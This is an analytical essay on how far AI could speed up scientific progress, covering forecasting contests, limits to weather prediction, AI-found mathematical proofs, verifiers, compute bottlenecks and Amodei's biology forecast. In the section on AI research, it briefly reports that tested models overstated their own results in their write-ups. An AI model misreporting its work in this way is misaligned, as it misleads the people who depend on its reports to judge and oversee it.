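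The room for improvement also depends on when someone makes the forecast. On the eve of the election, Morris's polling model gave Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House, so even a perfect forecaster could hardly have done better. Its average probability for the Senate since late May was only 57%, so a forecaster who could predict the result in the spring would have had a large advantage.

### How much room is left above the experts

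Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no AI has clearly outperformed expert teams. But the evidence would look the same if AI were on course to outperform them. The bots' scores rose from −20 to −1.25 within a year, and one further season near zero is too little to show that they have stopped improving.

Daniel Reeves thinks gains in forecasting will stop. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets had errors only 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's for sports and 6% smaller for box-office revenue. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that sports leagues deliberately match their teams evenly, which makes the results unusually hard to predict. Experts on Metaculus improve on blind guessing by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the markets' improvement over blind guessing in sports.

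Alexander makes three rough estimates of how good a forecaster could get, by assuming that AI will bring as large an improvement as earlier advances in forecasting or chess did. If skilled forecasters gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, his best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the comparison. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. Even the smallest of the three gains would be worth nearly 8 points under the Metaculus formula. The margin of error in the spring contest was under 4 points, so a few more seasons should show whether he is right.

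### Chaos and the two-week limit

Weather forecasters also do worse the further ahead they look, and they understand the reason much better. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. The equations contained no randomness, but they were chaotic, meaning tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially.

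If the error doubles every *d* days, the time until a forecast becomes useless is

days = *d* × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

The returns to more accurate measurement are also logarithmic. When forecast errors double every 1.5 days, measuring the atmosphere ten times as accurately adds five days of useful forecasts, and a hundred times as accurately adds ten. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) reports a similar figure from detailed simulations, in which a tenfold reduction in the starting error extended useful forecasts by up to five days.

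Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than the formula suggests. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large storms, and they spread to the larger features. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed ten days. Lorenz estimated that the limit for the real atmosphere is about two weeks.

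AI weather models have made good progress within that limit. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on 39 years of past weather. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, then repeats the step with its own output to forecast further ahead. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, whereas the physics-based model needs a supercomputer. The European Centre has run its own AI model alongside the physics-based one since February 2025 and reports gains of up to 20% on some measures.

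By the formula above, a 20% smaller error extends a forecast's useful range by about half a day. Physics-based forecasts have gained roughly one day per decade, so AI brought perhaps five years of ordinary progress at once and greatly reduced the computing needed. AI forecasting still depends on the older method, because its training data and starting conditions come from physics-based models that combine equations with observations.

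Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, used GraphCast to test the two-week limit. They compared the model's forecasts for dates in 2020 with the weather that followed, then worked backwards to find small changes to the starting conditions that would have reduced the error. With those changes, the error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

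Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because finding the changes required knowing the later weather. Some of the changes also only corrected GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by no more than 21%. Selz and Craig (2023) had also found that very small errors grow more slowly in Pangu-Weather than in the real atmosphere, so anyone relying on the model would wrongly conclude that there is no limit. If GraphCast has the same fault, its results can't refute a limit that comes from the fast growth of small errors. The experiment suggests that better starting conditions could improve forecasts considerably, but it doesn't disprove the two-week limit.

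### Patterns that people cannot grasp

Noah Smith replies to Chollet that some things may be too complicated for simple laws without being chaotic. He calls the patterns in them "cloud laws", which are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation, with little success, and then language models learned to converse without anyone writing the rules down. Smith suggests that economics, politics, plasma and turbulence may work the same way. He thinks an AI can use patterns that nobody could put into words, an advantage that better tools would not give people, because people in a group have to explain their ideas to one another.

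Language is an easy case for Smith, since every child learns to speak and the patterns evidently fit inside a human head. Weather is a harder test, and the results partly support him. GraphCast learned from data, without the equations of motion programmed in, and forecast better than models built on those equations. But physicists already knew the equations, and the gain in accuracy was modest. In politics, the bots nearly tied with the experts, so there is no sign yet of large patterns that people had missed.

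### Choosing what to measure

Election and weather forecasting are limited as evidence about science, because forecasters mostly have to work with existing information. Scientists can gather more, and their ability affects which information they get. Suppose one of 1,024 components is faulty, and a test can tell whether any group of them contains the fault. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average, while testing half of the remaining components each time takes ten. No intelligence could guarantee an answer in fewer than ten, since each test can at best halve the possibilities. Chollet's bound therefore applies to experiments too, but a researcher who starts far above the minimum can improve a great deal. Nobody has measured how far above it working scientists usually are.

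Scientists also need to predict what will happen if they change something, and AI is weaker at that. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would affect the chances of another. Experts he spoke to think the systems are still behind top superforecasters on these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. No one can rerun an election that way, but scientists can make much the same comparison with a controlled experiment in a laboratory.

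## Mathematics and AI research: discovery without a laboratory

Mathematicians and AI researchers rarely need a laboratory, because their experiments are computations. If running many fast copies of an AI speeds up discovery anywhere, it should do so in these two fields. They differ in how much computation it takes to check an answer. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but the surest way to find out whether a new training method works on a large model is to train one that way.

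### The results of autumn 2026

In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture. If it is true, even a poor approximate solution to one kind of problem, with many constraints to satisfy at once, can be extremely hard to find. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, along with papers on hundreds of other open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. Both statements describe the release as a whole and may not apply to the Unique Games proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

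It is also unclear how long the proof took. The manuscript is dated 23 September, but Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of it reached Dor Minzer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 11 September. Three days later, Minzer, who had spent seven years on related questions, and two doctoral students posted their own 95-page proof of a weaker result online, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

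3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with *n*. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic published its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Neither company has disclosed how much compute it used. The two companies paid for much the same discovery within weeks of each other, the kind of duplication Trammell warns about.

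The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a staff member asked an unreleased Claude model to prove it. The model failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI's release included a partial result that limits the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly *x*^(1/2). For primes below 10^16, those limits are about 10^14 and 10^8.

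On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In his account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem, after which Claude far outpaced him. His timeline covers the 41 days from an OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November, but he and Claude had already been working together for months. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without such an exceptional guide. Grey Enlightenment (2026), in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's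 compute he used.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that finds one without using randomness, in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. OpenAI had released that model only about a week before, so the work probably took days unless the researchers had early access. They have not disclosed how much compute they used.

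In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It later revealed that it had used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, according to The Next Web. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September and that OpenAI announced the result a week later. The human contribution is disputed, because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems and OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how its effort started.

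The results also don't settle whether the models are unusually clever or unusually thorough. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who thought the model behind an earlier result had executed brilliantly without inventing anything fundamentally new. It also quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to problems that only have a reputation for being hard. The Unique Games proof seems more inventive. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years and saw in this one a completely new and bizarre construction.

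### How copies can replace cleverness

A verifier allows an AI that usually fails to be useful. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The table shows the number of attempts needed for other values of *p*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average October result cost $100 to $1,000, and the last column assumes $500 per attempt.

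| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $14,500 |
| 1% | 299 | $149,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $1.5 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | $1.5 billion |

If all the copies start at once, 299 attempts take no longer than one. A proof checker rejects the wrong proofs, so nobody has to read them to find the right one.

For a single hard problem, more attempts can be a better use of compute than more training. If ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a correct proof by 2.2, as Mertens and colleagues found for exam answers, a model with a 1% chance per attempt would improve to about 2.2%. The chance of at least one correct proof in 30 attempts would rise from 26% to 49%, whereas 300 attempts by the old model would have a 95% chance. Theorems may not behave like exam questions, however. A better model also improves the odds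 on every problem, while the developer has to pay for extra attempts on each one.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose programs, runs and scores them automatically, and develops the best ones further. When researchers tried it on 67 mathematical problems, it improved on the best known answer for 23 and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

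The formula may also help explain why the proofs surprised forecasters. While *p* is one in a million, even a rich company will fail to solve a problem. Once *p* reaches 1%, a company can solve it for the price of a car or two. Ability may have improved steadily between those points, but an observer who counts solved problems sees no progress and then a sudden success. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026.

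Outsiders can seldom estimate *p*, because companies publicise successes more than failures. In August, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that there had been failures. OpenAI did give the total number of problems for its October release, in which its model solved 372 of about 4,000. Solving 9% of the problems does not imply a 9% chance of success per attempt, because the model might solve those 372 almost every time and have no chance on the others.

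### When more attempts stop helping

The formula assumes that one attempt's failure does not make another's more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem needs an idea that no copy of a model will ever try, and that otherwise each attempt has a 2% chance of success. A single attempt still has a 1% chance of success. But the chance that at least one of 299 attempts succeeds falls from 95% to about 50%, and even a million attempts would not raise it above 50%.

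People have such blind spots too. According to Scientific American, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture, and the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks belief in the conjecture had probably held people back from disproving it. So a different kind of mind can help even if it is no cleverer. A laboratory with a thousand copies of one model might therefore do better to replace some of them with another company's model, or to tell half of the copies to look for a disproof.

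Large numbers of attempts also achieve little when *p* is close to zero. In *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026), a hobbyist describes running an AI agent on the hypothesis for six months. The agent completed more than 200 rounds of research without finding a proof. Two hundred independent failures would show only that *p* was probably below 1.5%, which would be consistent with a problem that needs another thousand attempts or one that needs a trillion.

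Breaking a problem into parts can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to solve it. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model has a 1% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right in a single attempt is 1 in 10^20. If a verifier can check each step separately, the model needs about 100 attempts per step on average, or about 1,000 in total. The steps may have to be done in order, which takes ten rounds instead of one. Somebody also has to work out what the steps are. Alpöge's choice of a simplified setting seems to have been a contribution of this kind, and it may have helped more than any number of extra copies of the model.

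Finally, repeated attempts need a reliable verifier. Suppose one attempted proof in 10,000 is correct and a tired reviewer accepts 1% of the wrong ones. After 10,000 attempts, the reviewer will have accepted about a hundred wrong proofs along with about one correct one. Making more attempts doesn't improve that ratio.

Lean, a programming language for proofs, largely solves this problem in mathematics by checking that every step follows from the ones before. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs within a day. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask, so somebody has to read the statement. Epoch AI checks answers to its own set of 68 open problems with Comparator, a program designed to resist cheating.

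Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof at release. The next day, the company withdrew three papers and repaired 14 because of a sign error, according to Huxiu. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the repository included a warning that some of the results without a formal proof might have problems. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in advanced mathematics, but a company that can produce hundreds of papers at once can easily produce more than specialists have time to check.

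A checker also cannot explain why a theorem is true. Mathematicians who want to know that have to read the proof, and reading has become the bottleneck. Aaronson wrote the day after the October release that people had understood almost none of the proofs, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. Marcus says that the Riemann proof is 250,000 pages long and that nobody has yet drawn a general lesson from it. Understanding need not take long, though, since researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of the original.

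### AI research has a more expensive verifier

After the Riemann proof, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that its methods should work for anything with a definite test, including improving AI's ability to build AI. Williams gives equal weight to the possibility that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Much depends on what counts as a definite test. An AI researcher can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, but has no such test for whether a research question was worth asking. Each measurement of loss also uses compute, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

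In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), one of two studies of AI research that support them, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

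The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Both studies are small. The first covers one training method, and the second covers two questions. The models in Epoch AI's main comparison also predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Still, the studies suggest that in mid-2026, AI was much better at carrying out research than at deciding what research to do. Verification was part of the problem. An agent that overstates its own results is a poor judge of which attempt to keep, and running more copies of it would not fix that.

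The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. Previously, even the author with the shortest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

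That estimate doesn't contradict the two studies, because an AI that only does the engineering can still speed up a laboratory whose people supply the ideas. But by Amdahl's law, the speed-up levels off once coming up with ideas takes most of the remaining time. The forecast of full replacement in 2027 therefore depends on AI improving quickly at the open-ended part, where Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues found it weakest. Progress in mathematics gives some reason to expect this, since Claude went from failing at the Riemann hypothesis to helping to prove it in about three months, although it had a proof checker and a gifted human guide.

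### When progress sustains itself

If AI eventually does all of the research, each improvement in AI will also enlarge the research workforce. Whether that can offset sublinear returns depends on how quickly better algorithms get harder to find.

Let *A* be the amount of AI work that a company gets from a fixed set of chips, and let *R* be all the research it has done so far. Suppose that

*A* ∝ *R*^*r*

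Doubling *A* then requires *R* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the workforce, because the same chips then do twice as much work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, which is less time if *r* is greater than 1 and more time if *r* is less than 1.

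The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make *A* about a thousand times as large.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

If ability still grows only as the logarithm of effective compute, that thousandfold increase produces three equal gains in ability. With *r* at 1.2, those gains take 2.9, 2.0 and 1.4 years. With *r* at 0.7, they take about 5, 13 and 35 years. Returns would still be logarithmic, but self-improvement could therefore offset them by making a company's effective compute grow faster and faster.

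Nobody knows *r* well. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes values that lead to fast acceleration and values that lead to a rapid slowdown. *r* could also fall over time as researchers use up the easier improvements. The calculation also assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much useful research, and Trammell's argument about duplicated work is a good reason to doubt this.

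### Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute

The calculation also ignores experiments. If a company has twice as many AI researchers but no more chips, each researcher has half as much compute for testing ideas. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute and labour start out equally important and only labour grows, by a factor *L*, the pace of research rises by

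(0.5 + 0.5 × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law with half the work accelerated. When σ is 1, it becomes the square root of *L*.

| σ | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

Small differences in σ greatly change how much additional AI researchers could speed up progress. If σ is 0.5, a company with a million AI researchers and no new chips could at most double its pace of research, and self-improvement would soon stall. If σ is 0.9, the limit is so high that other constraints would probably slow research first.

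Davidson, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argues that scarce compute would not stop such an explosion early on. Economists have mostly estimated σ in ordinary industries, with far smaller changes in labour than AI could bring. Better researchers could learn more from the same compute by designing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models and stopping hopeless runs early. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips train more models. He adds that algorithms have kept improving even though training runs have grown so quickly that companies can now run fewer experiments near the size of their largest models.

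*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates σ from data on research staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they treated all research compute as alike, σ was well above 1, which would mean that researchers could readily make up for a shortage of chips. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest current models, σ was close to zero, which would mean that extra researchers without extra compute would add almost nothing.

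The disagreement is therefore largely about how big an experiment has to be. If tests on small models reliably predict what will work on large ones, a fixed stock of chips can support many AI researchers. Scaling laws are some evidence for this, since developers use them to predict a large model's loss from small ones, but a predictable loss doesn't guarantee that every new algorithm will also work on large models. Data from four companies cannot settle the question, especially because staff and compute grew together over the period, which makes their effects hard to separate.

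Ability seems to have been the more immediate limit for the models that Epoch AI tested, because they had a budget for experiments and still fell far short of the human method.

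## The forecast of a century of biology in ten years

Biologists can't test most of their ideas by computation alone. They have to grow cells, breed animals and treat patients, and more computer chips don't speed up any of that. Biology is therefore a hard test for the claim that a large, fast AI would transform science, yet the best-known defence of that claim is mainly about biology. *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024, predicts that AI will achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. Amodei expects it to eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan, though he describes the whole forecast as guesswork. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he also runs a company that sells AI.

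### From millions of copies to ten times the discoveries

The five to ten years begin when "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and operating laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases the speed on 2024 models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds.

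Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, invents new methods and directs robots or human staff, much as a professor directs graduate students. Many biologists expected little from AI because they saw it as a way to analyse data, and analysis can't make up for bad data. By Amdahl's law, if analysis takes a tenth of a project's time, making it instantaneous speeds up the project by only 11%. A virtual biologist could also speed up the rest of the work, or find a plan that needs less of it.

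Amodei thinks biologists make only about one major discovery a year, but that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and optogenetics, which makes neurons fire when light shines on them.

He believes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some could have come years earlier, and many came from small projects that nobody thought promising. Most don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time. If biology advances in proportion to the number of these discoveries, making them ten times as often would produce a century of progress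 in ten years.

### Five limits on intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. The marginal return to pilots is close to zero for an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei wants people to ask how large the marginal return to intelligence is, and he lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI.

| Limit | Example | A possible way round it |
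|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Replace experiments on live animals with experiments on cells |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have too little data to choose between their theories | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system | In biology, tools that isolate one effect; in chaotic systems, very little |
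| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or the science behind it |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back severely at first and less over time, as it finds ways around them. Biologists have already found some. In a pooled CRISPR screen, they switch off different genes in different cells, grow millions of these cells together for a few weeks, and use sequencing to see which ones survived. The cells grow no faster, but one experiment can test nearly all of the roughly 20,000 human genes.

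Amodei also accepts part of the sceptics' case. He says in a footnote that powerful AI will probably help to build even more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people might imagine because intelligence has decreasing marginal returns. His forecast therefore depends on there being a great many useful discoveries that very good scientists could make but too few of them are looking for, rather than on an AI far beyond human ability.

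### Why a century won't fit into one year

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. His reason is that experiments take time and scientists have to repeat them, because they can't deduce everything in advance. He isn't objecting to the pace itself, since the average pace would be at least as high in the second case.

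Suppose a project needs four successive rounds of experiments and each round takes six months. The project will take at least two years, however many copies of an AI the laboratory runs. With enough equipment, the laboratory could run a thousand such projects at once and finish them all in two years. Over ten years, it could complete five generations of projects, each building on the last.

The forecast depends on the length of the chains of dependent discoveries. A century of human biology fits into the decade if it consists of five generations of discoveries, with many separate discoveries in each, but it takes 40 years if it consists of 20, unless the AI can shorten the generations or skip some of them. Amodei thinks many discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, but he doesn't estimate the length of the longest chains. For some discoveries, the last step alone may take too long. He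 concedes that even if a treatment doubled the human lifespan, people might not know it by the end of the decade.

### Whether past discoveries waited for talent

CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a discovery that came late. He says biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. The history is less favourable to his argument, because the researchers who found the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 didn't know their function. In 2005 several teams noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, and a 2007 experiment confirmed that the system protects bacteria from infection. The editing method followed five years later, in 2012.

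Once biologists understood CRISPR, they needed about five years to turn it into a tool. Most of the delay came before they understood it, and talent alone could not have removed all of it. To notice that parts of CRISPR match virus DNA, somebody needed a good collection of virus DNA, and biologists had sequenced very few viruses in 1987. A tireless reader of DNA databases might well have noticed the match before 2005, but not two decades earlier.

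Optogenetics is also a mixed case. Francis Crick suggested in 1999 that light would be an ideal way to control neurons. In 2003 researchers described a suitable light-sensitive protein from algae, and two years later another team used it to make neurons fire, so researchers seem to have needed the right protein first. But biologists had known since about 1980 of a related microbial protein that can silence neurons, and nobody showed that it worked in neurons until 2007. An AI that knew both microbiology and neuroscience might have found this use decades earlier.

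The fact that a few people make several major discoveries each is weaker evidence than Amodei suggests. Successful scientists attract money, good students and the newest instruments, which would help them succeed again even if they were no more able than their rivals. Amodei answers that many of the projects had little money. But hindsight makes such projects look more obvious than they were, because nobody lists the neglected oddities that led nowhere. If one oddity in a thousand leads to a major tool, and checking each takes a year of laboratory work, finding a tool takes a thousand years of laboratory work on average. More copies of an AI would suggest plenty of oddities, but they would reduce that work only if they could tell which ones were worth checking.

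Amodei quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought scientific progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order. Brenner's ranking supports Amodei's emphasis on tools. It also suggests that even an AI that is good at having ideas would often have to wait for new techniques.

### Whether ten times the discoveries means ten times the progress

Amodei credits major discoveries with more than half of progress in biology. Suppose the share is exactly half, and the other half continues at its old pace. Ten times the discoveries then gives

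0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times the progress

That calculation treats the two halves as independent. If every advance requires finding a new tool and then spending equally long on ordinary work with it, Amdahl's law applies, and speeding up the discovery of tools tenfold makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei would reply that the rest of biology mostly follows from the major discoveries, and that AI would speed up the ordinary work as well. He may be right, but the forecast then depends on the speed of ordinary laboratory work, and he gives much less evidence about that.

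Regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment in late 2023, 11 years after the invention of the editing method. At that speed, only tools invented at the very start of Amodei's decade would cure anybody by the end of it. He expects much shorter delays, including about a year to test and approve a drug that works very well.

It is also unknown whether each additional tool would add more or less than the one before. A second method of editing genes helps less than the first did, which suggests that returns to discovery diminish. But tools can be more useful in combination, as gene editing and sequencing are in a pooled screen. Ten tools can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If even a few per cent of those pairs are useful, ten times the discoveries could bring more than ten times the progress.

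### Thinkism and its opposite

In *Thinkism*, published in The Technium in 2008, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against the belief that a machine smarter than humans would solve most technical problems within days. In one scenario from people who held this belief, the machine takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, orders some proteins by post and has working nanotechnology two days later. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism".

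Kelly argues that nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything published and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulations can run faster, but scientists have to check them against real cells, which also takes time. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles.

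Amodei, like Kelly, rejects the idea of instant progress, and Kelly has no doubt that a super-intelligent AI could speed up science. Kelly doesn't say by how much, so his argument is compatible with a tenfold gain. It rules out the two-day scenario, but gives little basis for estimating how many experiments a very good scientist could avoid.

Protein folding, the problem in Kelly's example, has since become a test of his argument. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of most natural proteins, and has done so for more than 200 million. Measuring that many in a laboratory would have taken millions of years of researchers' time. But AlphaFold could replace those experiments only after learning from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over about half a century.

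Eliezer Yudkowsky took a view close to the opposite of Kelly's in his May 2008 story *That Alien Message*. It is set on an Earth where the average person has an IQ of 140. The stars begin to flicker in a code, sending one bit per second, and stop after about seven weeks and 4.2 million bits. People work out that the message is a picture and spend ten years developing theories about the world it shows. A second picture then arrives, and by the third, people have a good account of that world's physics. Almost no time has passed for the aliens who sent the pictures.

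Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. In theory, each bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, and people get nowhere near that limit. He thinks a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third video frame of a falling apple.

A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the claim is wrong or at least misleading. One problem is that general relativity and Newton's theory differ by roughly one part in a billion for an apple near the ground, while a webcam can measure the apple's position only to about one part in a thousand. The video therefore couldn't show which theory was right. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would think of general relativity, not that it could confirm it,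 but a scientist usually needs to do both.

The story is also about physics, which Yudkowsky describes as not that complicated in an absolute sense. If a few short equations explain everything, a brilliant mind can find them with little data. But a human cell is the product of billions of years of evolutionary accidents, and no short equation describes its parts.

Even so, Yudkowsky's limit shows how much room there is for better experiments. If each test halved the possibilities, as with the 1,024 components, 28 perfectly reliable tests would be enough to find one disease-causing pair among the roughly 200 million possible pairs of human genes. Biologists have no experiment that can test half of the pairs at once. Someone has to do the experiments, as Kelly says, but they could reveal far more, as Yudkowsky says. Biologists often lack an instrument that can make the most informative measurement,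 which supports Amodei's emphasis on tools.

### A century in a decade from research effort alone

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar forecast from the total amount of research effort in the world, without predicting particular discoveries. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that running an AI of a given ability becomes ten times as efficient each year, while the hardware for running AI grows 2.5-fold. Together, these allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

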